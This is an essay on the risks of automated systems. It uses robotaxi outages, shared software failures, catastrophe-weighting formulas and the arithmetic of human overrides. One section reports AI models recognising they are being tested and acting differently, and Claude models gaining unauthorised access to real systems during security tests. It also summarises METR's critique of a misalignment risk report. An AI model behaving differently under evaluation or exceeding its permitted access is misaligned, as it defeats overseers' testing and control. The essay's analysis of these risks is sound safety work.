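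On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a subsidiary of the technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026), out of a local fleet of more than 1,000 (Caixin Global, 2026). Some passengers were stuck on an expressway. Police reported no injuries, though there were minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of stopped taxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

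Remote help seems to have failed in Wuhan as well. One passenger rang customer service more than 20 times before getting through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report that blamed a failure in the company's cloud system. Repairs took about four months. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the taxis had returned only to some outlying districts, and that the company still hadn't published the cause or the remedy. So outsiders can't tell whether the driving AI played any part, or whether other operators have the same weakness.

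The failure also affected companies that were not involved in it. China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars and asked local governments to review safety, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reported that some cities later resumed issuing them. Although the failure injured nobody, it led to a mild version of the freeze that RAND's researchers had feared.

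### Repairing every copy at once

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that engineers can repair a shared flaw in every copy, often within days, whereas people keep repeating each other's mistakes. If one person learns never to drive when tired, millions of others still have to learn it for themselves, as does each new generation of drivers. Regulators can also suspend a whole fleet overnight, which they can't do with every careless driver.

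Fast repair can greatly reduce the deaths from a shared failure. In the worked example, if the yearly chance of such a failure is 1 in 100, machines cause 51 deaths a year on average. If the operator can always stop the failure after the first 10% of the deaths, the average falls to six, the same as if the failure were ten times rarer. For machines to do better than human error, the operator would have to stop the failure before 18% of the deaths had occurred.

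That can happen only if there is a warning, the first harm is small, and the repair comes before the next failure. All three held for the A320, where one frightening flight led to a recall within a month. There was also a warning with the 737 MAX, but the first crash killed 189 people and the repair came too late to prevent the second.

A fast repair may not work. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere.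 It said the Burlingame incident had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo had a warning and little harm resulted, but its corrections hadn't solved the problem.

Learned behaviour may be harder to repair than conventional code. Boeing's engineers could make MCAS compare two sensors and limit how often it acted. A self-driving car, however, learns to recognise work zones partly from examples, and work zones vary so much that engineers can't easily be sure they have covered them all. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for as the company expanded to 15 US cities.

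Someone also has to identify the fault before it can be repaired. Koopman points out that a recall normally deals with a specific defect, such as weak brakes. Regulators don't usually recall a car just because it crashes more often than others for reasons nobody can find. If a shared flaw slightly raises the chance of many different kinds of crash, people could die from it for years without anyone noticing a pattern.

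In other cases the failure disables the means of repair. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in less than 80 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand. A car that relies on a mobile network for both remote help and updates could have the same problem if an earthquake knocked out the network.

Repairing a flaw after its first failure protects people least when that failure happens in every copy at once. If a flaw made all the cars in a country accelerate in the same minute, most of the deaths would come before anyone understood what was happening. Such an event could happen by chance, but an attacker could also cause it deliberately, and would have every reason to avoid smaller failures that would reveal the flaw first. The Jeep's weakness could be repaired with little harm because the people who found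 it wanted the manufacturer to know.

Operators can limit the harm from events they see coming. Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road before heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and then paused the service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. Waymo had coped less well with the Fourth of July, although the date was predictable. Its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the city, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026).

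### Staged releases

Companies can also stop a bad update from reaching every copy by releasing updates in stages. They send each new update to perhaps 1% of the fleet, watch for problems, and then send it to the rest in steps. If an update in the worked example would kill 5,000 people as soon as the whole fleet ran it, a trial on 1% of the fleet would kill about 50. CrowdStrike sent its update to all its customers at once, and adopted staged releases for such updates afterwards.

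A short trial can catch faults that appear quickly, but it is unlikely to catch faults that need a rare trigger. If a certain kind of solar storm happens once in ten years, a two-week trial has only about a 0.4% chance of including one. The A320's software could easily have passed such a trial.

Releasing updates cautiously also delays urgent repairs. If attackers are exploiting a weakness, a company that releases the fix gradually over a month leaves most of its fleet exposed for much of that month. If it sends the fix to everyone immediately, a mistake in the fix becomes a new shared failure. Companies can prepare for such mistakes by keeping an older version they can restore, as Airbus could on most of its aircraft.

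### Several designs instead of one

Another defence is to avoid identical copies. The A320 has two main types of flight-control computer, which different firms built with different processors and software, so that one bug is unlikely to disable both. If two designs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million.

However, it is hard to make designs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program from the same specification, then ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. The versions were generally reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made similar mistakes. If two designs each fail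 once in 1,000 uses, and one fails in a tenth of the cases where the other does, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

Driverless taxis from rival companies may also rely on the same technology, such as chips, mapping data or a mobile network. A power cut that turns off traffic lights affects all of them. Companies that build on the same underlying AI model would share its flaws too, even if their products looked different.

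Even real diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of deaths. Suppose five companies each run a fifth of the fleet in the worked example, with independent software, and each has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a shared failure that kills 1,000 people. The average is still six deaths a year. The chance of at least one disaster in 30 years rises from 3% to 14%, but each disaster kills a fifth as many people, and one that kills 5,000 becomes almost impossible. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much extra weight very large disasters deserve.

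Diversity has a clearer benefit if people learn from failures. After the first company's disaster, the other four can check whether their cars have the same weakness, and people can still get around while the failed fleet is off the road. But each company has fewer cars and less data to learn from. If its cars improve more slowly as a result, the additional deaths from ordinary crashes could cancel the benefit.

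### Machines that behave differently in tests

All of these defences rely on testing, and a test is useful only if the machine behaves the same way afterwards. People can deliberately design a machine to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that reduced emissions properly only during official tests. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

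An advanced AI model may also come to behave differently without anyone having planned it. Some models can recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 treating a situation as a test, and letting this affect what it did, in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The effect might be harmless, but without that information the test results are difficult to interpret.

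A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed one case from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Developers can fix a fault in every copy only after they notice it, and the first sign may be in one transcript among millions.

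METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, has examined how much reassurance such testing can give. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

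METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR said the company made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. Anthropic acknowledges some of the same problems. The limitations listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

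This is a serious problem for the long-run argument, whose second step is that machines improve. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, improving it gradually removes the reason to trust it. And since every copy has the same training, a harmful tendency that appears only in real use could affect the whole fleet.

The worry that an AI system might recognise tests and behave differently in them applies more to general-purpose models that might one day control hospital equipment, power grids or weapons than to today's driverless taxis. There is no evidence that the taxis' software does this, and Waymo's crash record comes from public roads, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that cars drive the same way in tests and in real use. For general-purpose models, a careful staged release would provide better evidence than laboratory tests, because the first stage is already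 real use. But it would reveal a harmful tendency only if the model behaved in that first stage as it would once it had wider control.

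## Weighing one disaster against many ordinary deaths

In the worked example of a shared failure, human error kills 10 people a year in separate accidents, while machines kill an average of six. Five of those six deaths come from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 5,000 people. The machines cause fewer deaths on average, but many people would hesitate to choose them because they think a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or because they care who the victims are.

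### Counting every death equally

The simplest way to compare one disaster with many ordinary deaths is to count every death equally and choose the option expected to cause fewer. Governments usually do this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain that standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value for each life (about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency at the time) and adds nothing extra when deaths happen together.

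The best argument for this method is based on each person's risk. Suppose one million people all face the same danger. Human error gives each person a 10-in-a-million chance of dying in a year, and the machines give each a 6-in-a-million chance. Anyone who cared only about their own survival would choose the machines. Anyone who rejects the machines for fear of the disaster is asking all one million people to accept a higher risk of death so that fewer of them die at the same time. That is hard to justify to any one of them, since a victim loses just as much in a small accident as in a large one.

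This argument leaves out the people a disaster harms without killing. Hospitals that cope easily with a few casualties a month can't treat thousands in one evening, and a town might lose most of its nurses or teachers at once. Counting all the deaths, including those of patients who die because the hospitals are full, would answer part of this objection. The rest concerns grief, disruption and fear, which no death count includes.

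### Giving disasters extra weight

Catastrophe aversion means counting many deaths in one event as worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. Analysts often express it with an exponent, counting an event that kills n people as nᵃ. Every death counts equally if a is 1, but a large event counts for more than its death toll if a is above 1.

A single death counts as 1 whatever the exponent, so human error always scores 10. The machines score 1 + 0.001 × 5,000ᵃ.

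| Exponent a | Weight of each death in the disaster | Machines' score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.07 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 28.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 25,001 | 10 |

Slight catastrophe aversion is enough to reverse the result. Human control becomes the better choice once the exponent exceeds about 1.07, the point at which each death in the disaster counts as much as 1.8 ordinary deaths. The comparison therefore favors human control for anyone who thinks a death in a disaster is twice as bad as an ordinary death.

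The exponent also affects the case for dividing the fleet among five companies with independent software. Dividing it would not change the average number of deaths. At an exponent of 1.2, it would improve the machines' score from 28.5 to 20.9, which is still twice the human score.

Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 has the same effect as making the disaster 5.5 times as likely. Regulators are unlikely to know the chance of a disaster to within a factor of 5.5, since even decades without one provide little evidence of how likely it is. Two regulators who agree about how bad disasters are could therefore disagree about whether to trust the machines with control.

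### Limits on how often large accidents may happen

Regulators of chemical plants and flood defences have long dealt with the same problem. Many use an F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents that kill at least N people are expected. The regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and a site's curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, gives the line as C/nᵅ, where n is the number of deaths, C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α is the line's steepness. If α is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if α is 2, a hundred times rarer.

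The Dutch line for industrial sites has a steepness of 2 and a C of one in 1,000 years. An accident that kills at least 10 people should therefore happen at a given site no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. Authorities may approve a site that exceeds the line if they can justify the decision. Newer Dutch planning rules set no standard value for this group risk but require authorities to take it into account, according to *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, a guide by the law firm Stibbe.

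The Dutch formula sets a limit for a single site, so it is unfair to apply it to machines that serve a whole population. It would allow an accident that kills 5,000 people no more than once in 25 billion years, which makes the machines' disaster 25 million times too frequent. A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed a national rule that suits the example better. It takes the expected number of deaths a year and adds three standard deviations, a measure of how much the yearly toll varies. Human error then scores about 19 and the machines about 480. The committee's limit for an activity as voluntary as driving is 100, so human error would pass and the machines would fail, though Dutch roads, with about 650 deaths a year, would fail too.

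These limits also leave out the deaths that a new technology prevents. That makes sense for a chemical plant, because refusing to permit one rarely kills anyone. If a regulator refused the machines in the example, human error would still kill 10 people a year, so the regulator should compare the two risks before applying a limit to either.

Regulatory guidance differs on whether to give large accidents extra weight. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has since withdrawn, told inspectors of hazardous sites to rely on expected deaths because research had questioned explicit mathematical weights for large accidents. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions about whether a safety measure is worth its cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

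### Whether the public is averse to disasters

Supporters of steep limits often appeal to public opinion. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed experiments that asked people to make such choices and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

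In a survey of 222 people about safety on the London Underground, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. A study of road accidents by Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84, which would give the machines in the example a score of just 2.3. Officials may feel differently, as a study of 22 senior French administrators found strong catastrophe aversion. However, these administrators were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of other constraints on their decisions.

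The kind of hazard seems to matter too. A study of electricity generation found that people focused on how many deaths a nuclear accident would cause and paid little attention to its probability. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because they are rare and beyond an individual's control, whereas road accidents are familiar and drivers have some control over them. If so, replacing human drivers with one large fleet could make people dread road accidents as they now dread nuclear ones. Some people in Rheinberger's study said they would hold the authorities accountable for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as a random event. They might be less forgiving if investigators traced 5,000 deaths to one company's software update.

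People's answers also depend on how researchers word the question. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the first. When the researchers described the same results as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Since the wording alone can reverse the majority's choice, a regulator can't use surveys to determine whether the exponent should be 0.9 or 1.1.

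### Accidents as warnings

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that there is too little justification for any formula based only on the number killed. One reason is that people treat an accident as a signal of trouble to come, so its effect on society depends partly on what they learn from it. For example, the failure of Baidu's taxis in Wuhan killed nobody, so a formula that raises the number of deaths to a power would score it zero whatever the exponent. But China stopped issuing permits for driverless cars afterwards.

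The relationships between the victims can matter as much as their number. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they take separate planes, one dies and the other three mourn. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that all four live and a 25% chance that all four die. Each person's risk is 25% either way, and many families would rather fly together. The US president and vice president, however, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. An exponent above 1 would favor splitting up the family, and one below 1 would favor putting the president and vice president on the same plane.

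A better method is to estimate the consequences of a disaster directly. If analysts expect it to fill the hospitals, they can estimate how many other patients will die as a result. If they expect it to stop the use of machines for 20 years, they can add the deaths from that delay, as in the earlier example of a freeze on driverless cars. Analysts who also raise the death toll to a power would partly count the same harm twice.

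### Fair risks and large disasters

A preference for avoiding disasters can conflict with a preference for sharing risk fairly. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved this for formulas based on the number of deaths. Suppose two people face independent risks. If one is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. Giving each a 50% chance of dying seems fairer and keeps the average at one death, but it creates a 25% chance that both die. Someone who always prefers to share risks equally must therefore accept a wider range of death tolls, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

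Studies that put such choices to people have produced conflicting results. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk for every member. In a group of 100, for example, each person would face a 1% risk, which gives a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. Of the 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

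Those researchers also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. An equal division would give everyone a 10% chance of dying, while an unequal one would give half of them a 5% chance and the other half 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal shares. Either way, 10 people would die on average, but the standard deviation would be slightly higher with equal shares (3.00 deaths) than with unequal ones (2.96). The conflict Keeney identified is real, but it is very small in a case like this.

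Shared failures are different because the deaths are not independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney's assumption of independence makes his result less relevant to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to correlated risks. Dividing the fleet among five independent programs makes the largest disasters smaller without changing anyone's individual risk, so it raises no fairness objection.

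Staged releases can be less fair. If a company always tries new software in the same city, the people there face extra danger to protect everyone else. The company could spread that danger more evenly by starting in a different city each time.

### Losses with no recovery

An average is a good guide over the long run when good years can make up for bad ones, but a society destroyed in a bad year can't benefit from later good ones. Suppose that each year a policy has a 99% chance of raising a country's wealth by 10% and a 1% chance of destroying the country. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by about 9% a year, but the country has only a 37% chance of surviving for 100 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for 500. The average keeps rising because the country becomes extremely rich in the few outcomes where it survives.

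The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose example Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain deaths of 200 people. Both cause 200 deaths on average. Sunstein would deal with the first danger before the second, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. The survivors might have no working government, food supply or medical care, and they could not rebuild quickly.

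Some risks may have no usable average. Suppose accidents ten times as large are always ten times as rare. Accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people then contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill between 10 and 100, and so does each tenfold range above that. The total depends on how large an accident can get, which we can't learn from a safety record. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change, that cost-benefit analysis can't assess a risk if the probability of its outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse.

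A large country could recover from the disaster in the worked example, which kills 5,000 people at once. American road crashes kill that many in about eight weeks at the rate of early 2026. A machine in control of nuclear weapons could cause a disaster with no recovery, and its supporters could not justify that risk by pointing to the accidents it would prevent in later centuries. They would have to show that the machine was less likely than people to start a nuclear war, since keeping people in control also carries that risk.

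### One driver's choice and a designer's

The reasonable attitude to risk can also depend on who is making the choice. A machine that decides for people could be acting on behalf of its user, or of the designers and regulators who control many machines at once, and these people may have good reason to treat the same risk differently. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

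In one of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a collision that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks many human drivers would still stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people, and finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. Their choice implies an exponent above about 1.6.

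A designer decides what every car will do in that situation. Over 100,000 such cases, cars that stay in their lane would kill about 300 people and cars that change lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. A designer who copies the cautious driver is therefore almost certain to cause more deaths. Thoma gives a similar example of a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. For a single choice, the certain rescue seems reasonable. Over 100 choices, always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

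TU Delft gives a related example of a car with a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a fatal technical fault. A buyer might reasonably accept that risk. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 of the cars, the fault will kill one person a century on average, but if it sells 10 million, the fault will kill 100 people a year. Each buyer's risk is the same in both cases, but the second is a serious problem for the manufacturer and the regulator.

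For ordinary accidents, Thoma's argument favours counting deaths equally, which strengthens the case for machines that cause fewer deaths. But the argument assumes that the risks are independent. A designer who puts the same program in every car takes a single gamble on whether the whole fleet will share a failure, and adding cars does not make the result more predictable. In that respect the designer is like a driver who faces the choice once, so Thoma's argument gives no reason to ignore catastrophe aversion.

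The world might still be able to rely on the average. If 1,000 populations like the one in the example each had their own independent fleet, there would be about 30 disasters over 30 years. Machines would kill about 180,000 people and human error about 300,000, and the chance of the machines doing worse would be less than 1 in 10,000. If all 1,000 fleets ran the same software, the disasters could all happen at once, and the world could not rely on the average in this way.

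Some experts think machines should follow their users' attitudes to risk instead. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that designers of driverless cars should consider how much risk their expected customers would accept. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that lets passengers set how cautious the car is, but warns of liability problems if the car crashed on a risky setting. Following the user's attitude works better for medical tests, another of the paper's examples, because the patient bears most of the risk. A passenger's setting would also affect pedestrians, who have no say in it.

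Thoma recognises that the designer's perspective also has drawbacks. A car that minimises average deaths will sometimes make a choice that its owner finds reckless, and the owner may have to live with the memory of the result. Adopting the designer's perspective also gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

### Who dies

A count of deaths also leaves out who the victims are. In the thought experiment described earlier, driverless cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings. Koopman calls such a pattern a risk hot spot and considers it especially serious when the danger falls on a vulnerable group.

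The extra years of life that children lose do not explain the objection. Suppose that today's average victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years and a child another 70. Deaths would fall by 75% and years of life lost by 56%, so the driverless cars would still do much less harm in total.

A parent could still complain that the cars had made the roads more dangerous for children to protect adults. One reply is that everyone is a child first, so a person who grew up with these cars would face more danger as a child but almost none afterwards, and their lifetime chance of dying on the road would be about a quarter of today's. This doesn't help the children who die, but it means that the policy improves each person's chances before anyone knows who will die.

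Another of Koopman's hypothetical cases is harder to defend. Affluent people ride in driverless taxis and never die in them, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. The US had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so tripling them would bring the number to about 22,600. Total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%. But people who can't afford the taxis would, unlike the children, never join the group that benefits. They would face three times the risk on foot throughout their lives so that richer people could travel more safely.

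A larger weight for pedestrian deaths could account for this, but Koopman doubts that any single score can settle such conflicts, and would instead separately require that no identifiable group face substantially more risk. Dutch rules for industrial sites already work partly this way. They limit any one person's chance of dying in an accident, usually to one in a million a year for new homes or schools near a site, and also consider how many people an accident could kill.

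A pattern among the victims may also help engineers find the fault. If every death happened when a speeding car ran a red light at a school crossing, engineers would know where to start. Once they could repair the fault, society would no longer have to choose between the children and the 30,000 lives saved. A company that kept its cars on the road without repairing them could not excuse the deaths by pointing to the cars' average safety record.

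Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, so its record does not show this kind of transfer to cyclists. This evidence covers only one company and one group of road users. Regulators would need similar figures for pedestrians, children and people with disabilities, because deaths in these groups could increase while the overall average improved.

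### Why people demand more of machines

Surveys suggest that most people will accept self-driving cars only if they are much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged risks from self-driving cars and others from human drivers. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about one-hundredth of the current level.

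Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the reasons in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, and found two biases. People trusted an algorithm less than a person, and most people thought they drove better than average, so a car that was safer than the average driver did not seem safer to them than their own driving. Both biases were hard to overcome, and the researchers suggested that advocates of driverless cars might be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

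Trust is also low in later surveys. Koopman cites one from early 2025 by AAA, an American motoring organisation, in which about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier. These answers are about fear of riding, so they don't show how safe people think a car must be before regulators allow it.

Overconfidence is a poor reason to demand safer machines. A driver who wrongly believes they are better than average gains nothing by refusing a safer car, and puts the people they might hit at greater risk.

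One better reason to be strict with machines is that people did not choose the risk. The Dutch flood committee inferred from accident statistics that people accept about a one-in-100 yearly chance of death from mountain climbing, one in 10,000 from driving a car, and only one in a million from a nearby factory. The accepted risk from driving is 100 times that from the factory, which matches the improvement that half of Liu's respondents wanted. Someone who gives up the steering wheel becomes somewhat more like the factory's neighbour. But this reason does not apply to pedestrians, who never chose the risk from human drivers either.

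Shared failures are another reason to ask for a large improvement in ordinary accidents, because they can make a new technology much less safe than it appears from its record. If the machines in the worked example caused five ordinary deaths a year instead of one, they would seem twice as safe as people but would be no safer once shared failures were counted. The large improvement leaves a margin for disasters that have not happened yet.

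The same calculation shows how much a safety margin of this kind can protect against disasters. If machines are five times as safe as people in ordinary accidents, they still cause fewer deaths than people on average as long as the yearly chance of the disaster is below 1 in 625. If they are a hundred times as safe, that chance can rise only to about 1 in 505. At 1 in 500, the disaster alone kills 10 people a year on average, as many as human error does, so machines would be no safer than people even if they had no ordinary accidents. Demanding a fourfold or fivefold improvement is a sensible precaution, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet it if deaths fell by as much. Demanding a hundredfold improvement would keep people waiting much longer and add very little protection against disasters. People who fear shared failures would do better to ask for independent software,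 staged releases and evidence that operators can stop a failing fleet.

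## Who should overrule whom when human and machine disagree

Regulators and operators can take hours or days to decide whether to stop a failing fleet. Many people also want a compromise for individual decisions, in which the machine acts while a person watches and has final authority. This could combine the machine's low rate of ordinary errors with human common sense about strange situations, but a mistaken override turns a correct decision into an error.

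### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A supervisor cancels a share d of those wrong decisions, but also a share f of the correct ones. If cancelling a wrong decision always puts it right, and cancelling a correct one always makes it wrong, the error rate with the supervisor is:

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the error rate without a supervisor is e, and that the supervisor corrects a fraction d of the errors but cancels a fraction f of the correct decisions. The override helps only if the errors it corrects outnumber the correct decisions it cancels, that is, if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f.

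The table uses invented rates. The supervisor catches 60% of the machine's errors and cancels one correct decision in 200. Each row covers 10,000 decisions.

| Machine's errors | Errors the supervisor corrects | Correct decisions the supervisor cancels | Errors with the supervisor | How often the supervisor is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 48 | 248 | 86% |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 55% |
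| 20 | 12 | 50 | 58 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 1% |

The supervisor is equally good in every row, but the override halves the errors of the worst machine, barely helps the second, and nearly triples the errors of the third. It stops helping once the machine makes fewer than about 83 errors in 10,000 decisions. To improve on a machine wrong once in 100 decisions, a supervisor must be more than 99 times as likely to intervene when the machine is wrong as when it is right. For a machine wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the ratio is about 10,000.

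The last column matters more than either party's overall record. A person who makes more mistakes than a machine can still improve its decisions by intervening only when they have information the machine lacks, like Meehl's observer who knew about the broken leg. If all errors are equally bad, authority should go to whichever is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

Some errors often do more harm than others. Suppose that wrongly cancelling a decision causes only a delay, which does a tenth of the harm of a machine error. The supervisor then reduces total harm from 20 units to 13 for the machine with 20 errors, but still raises it from 1 unit to about 5 for the machine with one error. Stopping can also do more harm than a delay. The Waymo that halted in a freeway lane after a routing error led to a crash between two other vehicles.

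### Why people supervise machines badly

The formula treats the supervisor's skill as fixed, but supervising can reduce it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about factory control rooms and cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including watching for the machine's failures.

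Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can call the operator's attention to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

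Even an attentive supervisor can't check a computer's reasoning in time if the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, yet the designers may have installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". One solution is to make the computer decide at a speed and by a method that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

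That solution is harder to apply to AI systems whose reasoning nobody can easily follow. In a review of automation in medicine, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a tool sold as decision support has in practice replaced the clinician's decision if the clinician has no time to assess the factors behind its recommendation.

A person taking over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what state it was in. A supervisor who has to act immediately starts without that knowledge. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car after a prompt, in non-emergency conditions. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 200 feet in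 the shorter time and half a mile in the longer one.

This is a problem for Level 3 cars, which rely on a driver who has been free to do something else. Designers have to allow for drivers who respond too slowly. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In slower failures, well-practised emergency routines can give operators more time, provided they keep their skills.

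People also override machines that are working properly. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control. Watching a machine is dull, and running the plant by hand may have reassured the operators that they still could. Such overrides increase the number of correct decisions that people cancel, for reasons unrelated to the machine's reliability.

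### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is understandable, because checking takes effort and usually turns up no errors when the machine is good. Someone who reviews 100 decisions a day from a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 will see an error about once every ten days. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, that falls to about once every 100 days.

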